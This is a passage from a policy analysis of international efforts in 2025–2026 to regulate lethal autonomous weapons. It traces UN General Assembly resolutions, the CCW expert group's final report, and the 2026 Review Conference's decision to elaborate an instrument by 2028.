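Ninety-six states, about half the UN's membership, attended the consultations on 12 and 13 May 2025, compared with the 144 countries that were represented at a conference Austria hosted in Vienna in April 2024. In a video message, Guterres repeated his call for a treaty by 2026 and said that work around the world, including in the CCW, was "moving us in the right direction", according to the United Nations. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE, briefed delegates on its progress.

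The agenda covered the range of views in Guterres's report, so delegates could discuss the laws of war as well as the weapons' ethical and human rights implications, their effect on international security and their possible use by police and border forces. The campaign told the meeting that more than 120 states now favoured a treaty. It asked governments to use their next resolution, due that autumn, to set the goal of negotiating a treaty in 2026.

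Resolution 79/62 gave delegates two days to consider a report, but no authority to negotiate a treaty text or decide that negotiations should begin. At most, they could show the sponsors how much support a stronger resolution might attract.

Australia made the main case for staying in Geneva, on behalf of 21 states that included Canada, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. They argued that a process outside the GGE would "take us backwards rather than forwards" (Permanent Mission of Australia to the United Nations, *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2025). The GGE had military, technical and legal expertise and years of work behind it, and they said its March session had made progress. They also thought it had the best chance of producing an outcome every state could accept. They saw the New York meeting as a chance to inform the wider UN membership about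 the GGE and to invite more countries to join the CCW, as Singapore and Trinidad and Tobago had recently done.

Some of the 21 had made a fuller argument in their submissions to Guterres, according to Automated Decision Research. Finland, like other defenders of the CCW, wanted an agreement to include the countries developing, producing and using the weapons. Sweden warned that a parallel process without the support of key states could deepen divisions and undermine humanitarian law. This is a serious objection to a treaty negotiated without the support of the major military powers, although Russia and the United States had not agreed to a treaty in Geneva either. The GGE's mandate also ran until 2026, so governments could reasonably want to see what it produced before starting another process.

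The list of signatories was a bad sign for the campaign. Bulgaria, Germany and Luxembourg had supported a legally binding instrument in their replies to Guterres, and Portugal had joined the Ibero-American call for its "urgent negotiation". All four were presumably among the more than 120 states that the campaign counted as favouring a treaty, yet they had now signed a statement against negotiating it anywhere but Geneva.

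## The 2025 and 2026 resolutions and the Geneva Review Conference

### Resolution 80/57

The governments that wanted to keep the subject in Geneva got most of what they asked for in the Assembly's next resolution. Austria and 30 co-sponsors submitted the draft in autumn 2025, and the First Committee approved it on 6 November by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The plenary adopted it as Resolution 80/57 on 1 December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The Assembly called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the GGE's set of elements for an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations". It encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges" on the wider problems but set no date or place, so there was no follow-up to the New York talks of May 2025.

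Russia's delegate said that a limited number of states had merely repeated well-known positions in those talks, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). The committee was still willing to create new meetings, and on the same day it approved three days of exchanges in Geneva on military AI in general, under a separate resolution from the Netherlands and South Korea. Austria's group had presumably decided not to compete with the GGE in the last year of its mandate.

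That restraint seems to have won back some states. Abstentions in the plenary fell from 15 in 2024 to 7, and of the six eastern European states that had abstained on the previous resolution, only Poland did so again. India, which had voted no in 2023 and abstained in 2024, did neither this time.

The campaign had welcomed the draft in its October statement to the committee. After the vote, it called the outcome "extremely disappointing" for the second year running in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), because the text did not reflect the majority's wish to start treaty negotiations urgently. It also regretted the lack of further consultations, but it pointed to the phrase about future negotiation. It told supporters that "all eyes" must now turn to the GGE and the CCW's review conference in November 2026, which returned its attention to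 Geneva three years after it took its case to New York.

The American vote also changed in 2025. The United States had supported the 2023 resolution but voted no in the 2025 plenary, alongside Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The best guide to its reasons is its explanation for opposing the resolution on military AI, which Klare (2025) reported for the Arms Control Association in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The American delegation, which had voted for a similar resolution on military AI a year earlier, said the text risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Klare linked the reversal to President Trump's aim of American dominance in AI.

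In 2023 the United States had objected to a parallel process outside the GGE, but that objection barely applied to Resolution 80/57. Its vote against the resolution therefore probably had more to do with the administration's general hostility to international rules on AI than with Austria's text.

### The campaign's plan for 2026

The elements the Assembly wanted finished were in the rolling text, a draft that the GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced in 2024 and revised after each round of talks. In September 2025 Brazil told the GGE on behalf of 42 states that the text was already good enough to negotiate from. Other states later took the same position, including the African parties to the CCW as a group.

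The campaign built its strategy on this. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (August 2026) asked states to use the review conference to mandate negotiations on a CCW protocol. The campaign thought one year of negotiations would be enough, given how much work states had already done. By its count, 130 countries supported a legally binding instrument.

The campaign was accepting a text that lacked one of its two main demands, a ban on systems that target people, which the GGE had not addressed. It also warned that the group's growing focus on compliance with existing law risked playing down meaningful human control. It wanted negotiators to take up both problems later and said the choice of forum was "less important than starting the process itself".

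It also had a fallback in Article 8 of the CCW. Any party can send the UN Secretary-General a written proposal for a new protocol, and he asks the other parties for their views. If a majority agrees, which now means at least 65 of the 128 parties, he convenes a negotiating conference open to every state, including those outside the convention. Russia could not stop such a conference from meeting. But the campaign did not explain how the conference would make decisions. If it worked by consensus, any state that attended could still block the protocol.

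On paper, enough states supported negotiations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, 70 of them parties to the CCW. But these states had endorsed negotiations in general, and Brazil, in its latest joint statement on behalf of 47 of them, spoke of working with all delegations "towards a consensus outcome". Some might well refuse to join a conference that the major military powers opposed. A few of the 76 had not said that they wanted a legally binding result.

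### The GGE's final report

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. An AFP report carried by Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), described it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said that 128 countries had agreed to it, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), though they agreed only in the sense that no party objected. By that morning, Automated Decision Research had recorded national statements from 53 states in the session's formal meetings.

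In den Bosch presented the report the following week at a preparatory meeting for the review conference (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript). He called the agreed elements "a monumental result". They include a working definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems, which the GGE calls a characterisation, and a requirement for control and human judgement so that their use complies with the law of armed conflict. Other elements cover measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable.

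The definition mattered because China had wanted one before it would negotiate a ban. The American delegate told the preparatory meeting that a characterisation had "long eluded us" and praised the paragraphs on human judgement.

In August the campaign had asked states to make sure the text was "only strengthened, not cut down or weakened". The session failed by that standard, and several governments that had wanted more said so. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil said the final text had weaker language on prohibitions and no longer mentioned the weapons' reliability and predictability or traceability in their use. The text also no longer recognised that existing law prohibits weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate or limit.

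Ireland regretted the removal of ethical perspectives and of legal reviews for modified weapons. Norway regretted the absence of a requirement that a person authorise any material change to a weapon's mission or targets. Norway's concern is close to the campaign's main argument, because a commander who approves a set of targets has little control over a system that can later change them.

Some of this happened before the last week. Reaching Critical Will reported that early in 2026 some participants were already asking for missing language on predictability, traceability and reliability. According to Ireland, the chair's draft of 5 June recognised the need for all three, so delegations had evidently restored the language before losing it again.

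The ICRC called the report "a missed opportunity" because it recalled general legal principles instead of giving specific guidance to the people who develop and use the weapons. Even so, the ICRC joined Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Norway in calling the elements a sufficient basis for negotiations. The 76 states in the September count had backed earlier, stronger versions, but none of these governments withdrew support for negotiations because of the cuts.

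### Russia, the United States and the next mandate

The GGE's mandate was ending, so the review conference had to decide what, if anything, would replace it. At the preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate welcomed the report and wanted a new mandate, but said the group "should remain a forum for discussions". He repeated Russia's opposition to new restrictions. He said human control was important but that each state should decide what form it would take. A treaty on the campaign's model would take that decision away from states.

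The United States was less categorical. Its delegate said the group needed more time to work out how existing law applies to the weapons and when states should review modified systems. The delegate asked for a mandate of several years with more meetings, expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice, and spoke of work "to develop an instrument" but did not say whether it should be binding.

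Other states urged caution for reasons other than opposition to a treaty. Singapore said many would consider a binding instrument the "gold standard", but that it would hardly be effective without the states most capable of building the weapons. South Africa wanted a clear negotiating mandate and warned against moving the work outside the convention. Panama, by contrast, doubted that the GGE was worth keeping without a mandate to negotiate. If states merely renewed the old mandate, Panama wanted to cut the meetings to five days at most, and it suggested exploring Article 8.

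On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chosen to lead the conference's work on autonomous weapons, circulated a draft mandate. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that it provided for 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol at the end. Seven countries had already proposed a faster timetable of 25 days, all in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), summarising the Guardian's coverage, listed them as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

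The campaign also wanted the one-year deadline. It told states that a mandate without a specified outcome, or one aimed at anything less than a protocol, would be "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject".

### The First Committee vote of October 2026

While diplomats in Geneva were discussing Schialer's draft, the First Committee in New York approved that year's resolution, L.37, on 29 October by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted no. Stop Killer Robots announced the result under the headline *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The resolution still had to go to the plenary, which had voted on 1 or 2 December in both 2024 and 2025.

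According to Løvold, the draft asked the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" covering these weapons. This was the clearest request for negotiations in the four years of resolutions. In 2025 the Assembly had referred only to completing the elements with a view to future negotiations. Support in committee had since risen by seven votes.

The request had two limits. "An instrument" need not be legally binding, so a government could vote yes and still prefer guidelines. The Assembly also addressed the request to a body in which Russia and the United States, which had both just voted no, could each block it.

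### The Review Conference

Russia began obstructing before the conference opened. On 12 and 13 November, two annual CCW meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, ended without adopting their agendas. Løvold (2026) explained in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that Russia would accept the agendas only if observer organisations spoke in a single slot at the end of the day and avoided "politicised" remarks. Its target was the European Union, which often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. The United States and other states objected to Russia's conditions.

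The same dispute disrupted the review conference on its first day, 16 November, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Once delegates reached the subject, support for a treaty was broad. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour at the mid-point (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). If all 98 were parties to the CCW, they made up more than three-quarters of its membership. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), a clear majority backed a protocol by 2028, but only a dozen states supported the campaign's one-year deadline.

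The draft mandate then grew weaker over about a day and a half. The table follows Løvold's account of the wording.

| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Start of the conference | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
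| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A "protocol"; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol"; then the same without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
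| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", and no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The conference ended shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November, when it decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the agreement left open whether future measures would be legally binding.

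Most of the bargaining took place in private, and Løvold, who plainly favours a treaty, learned of parts of it second-hand. He reported that Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and that the head of its delegation said he had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. This fits what Russia had said publicly in September.

The American role in the final hours is less clear. Løvold blamed both countries for weakening the text, and The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report, listed the United States with Russia and Israel as opponents of binding measures. But the specific objections he described from the final night were Russian. The result was also fairly close to what the American delegate had outlined in September, with more years of work on an instrument whose legal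 force nobody had settled.

Any treaty supporter could also have vetoed the final wording, as the campaign had urged them to do with a mandate of this kind, but none did. They presumably feared that without a decision the GGE would lapse, leaving them with no process in Geneva.

### Progress or failure?

Reuters led with the agreement to hold talks aimed at regulating the weapons by 2028. An Associated Press report, which Arab News published as *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), emphasised the lack of a firm commitment.

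There is a reasonable case for the more hopeful reading. The GGE's 2023 mandate was for "a set of elements of an instrument", whereas the new one is for the instrument itself and has an end date. A protocol remains possible. Some treaty supporters had also been flexible about the form. Switzerland had said in September that it was open to combining binding and non-binding parts, and Norway had wanted room for guidelines alongside binding rules. The outcome also kept Russia and the United States involved, which was the priority for some governments.

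The weakness of this case is that delegates removed the disputed points. They could not agree to use the word "negotiate", to aim for a protocol or to mention prohibitions, and the group must settle all of these by consensus among the same states. Russia gave no sign in Geneva that it would drop its 2026 objections in 2028.

Nicole van Rooijen, executive director of Stop Killer Robots, responded that "delaying the creation of a legally binding instrument puts civilians and humanity at risk". She argued that armed forces were already using autonomous weapons technology on the battlefield, and she counted AI "in the targeting cycle" as part of that technology. That phrase also covers tools that recommend targets to people, which the campaign had earlier distinguished from autonomous weapons. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that also campaigns for a treaty,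 called the result "an empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years.

Løvold concluded that states serious about legal rules would have to pursue them elsewhere. Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, had reached that view before the conference began. She urged Norway and other countries to prepare a parallel process outside the CCW, modelled partly on the one that produced the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

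Article 8 is the less drastic alternative because it would keep the negotiations within the convention. The campaign had proposed using it if the conference could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a protocol. The conference did not agree on one, but what it did agree on makes Article 8 harder to use. At least 65 parties would have to ask for a second forum while the first was still meeting, and many of the 70 that seemed ready to negotiate in September had said they wanted to do so with everyone. Those states could now tell the campaign to wait until 2028.
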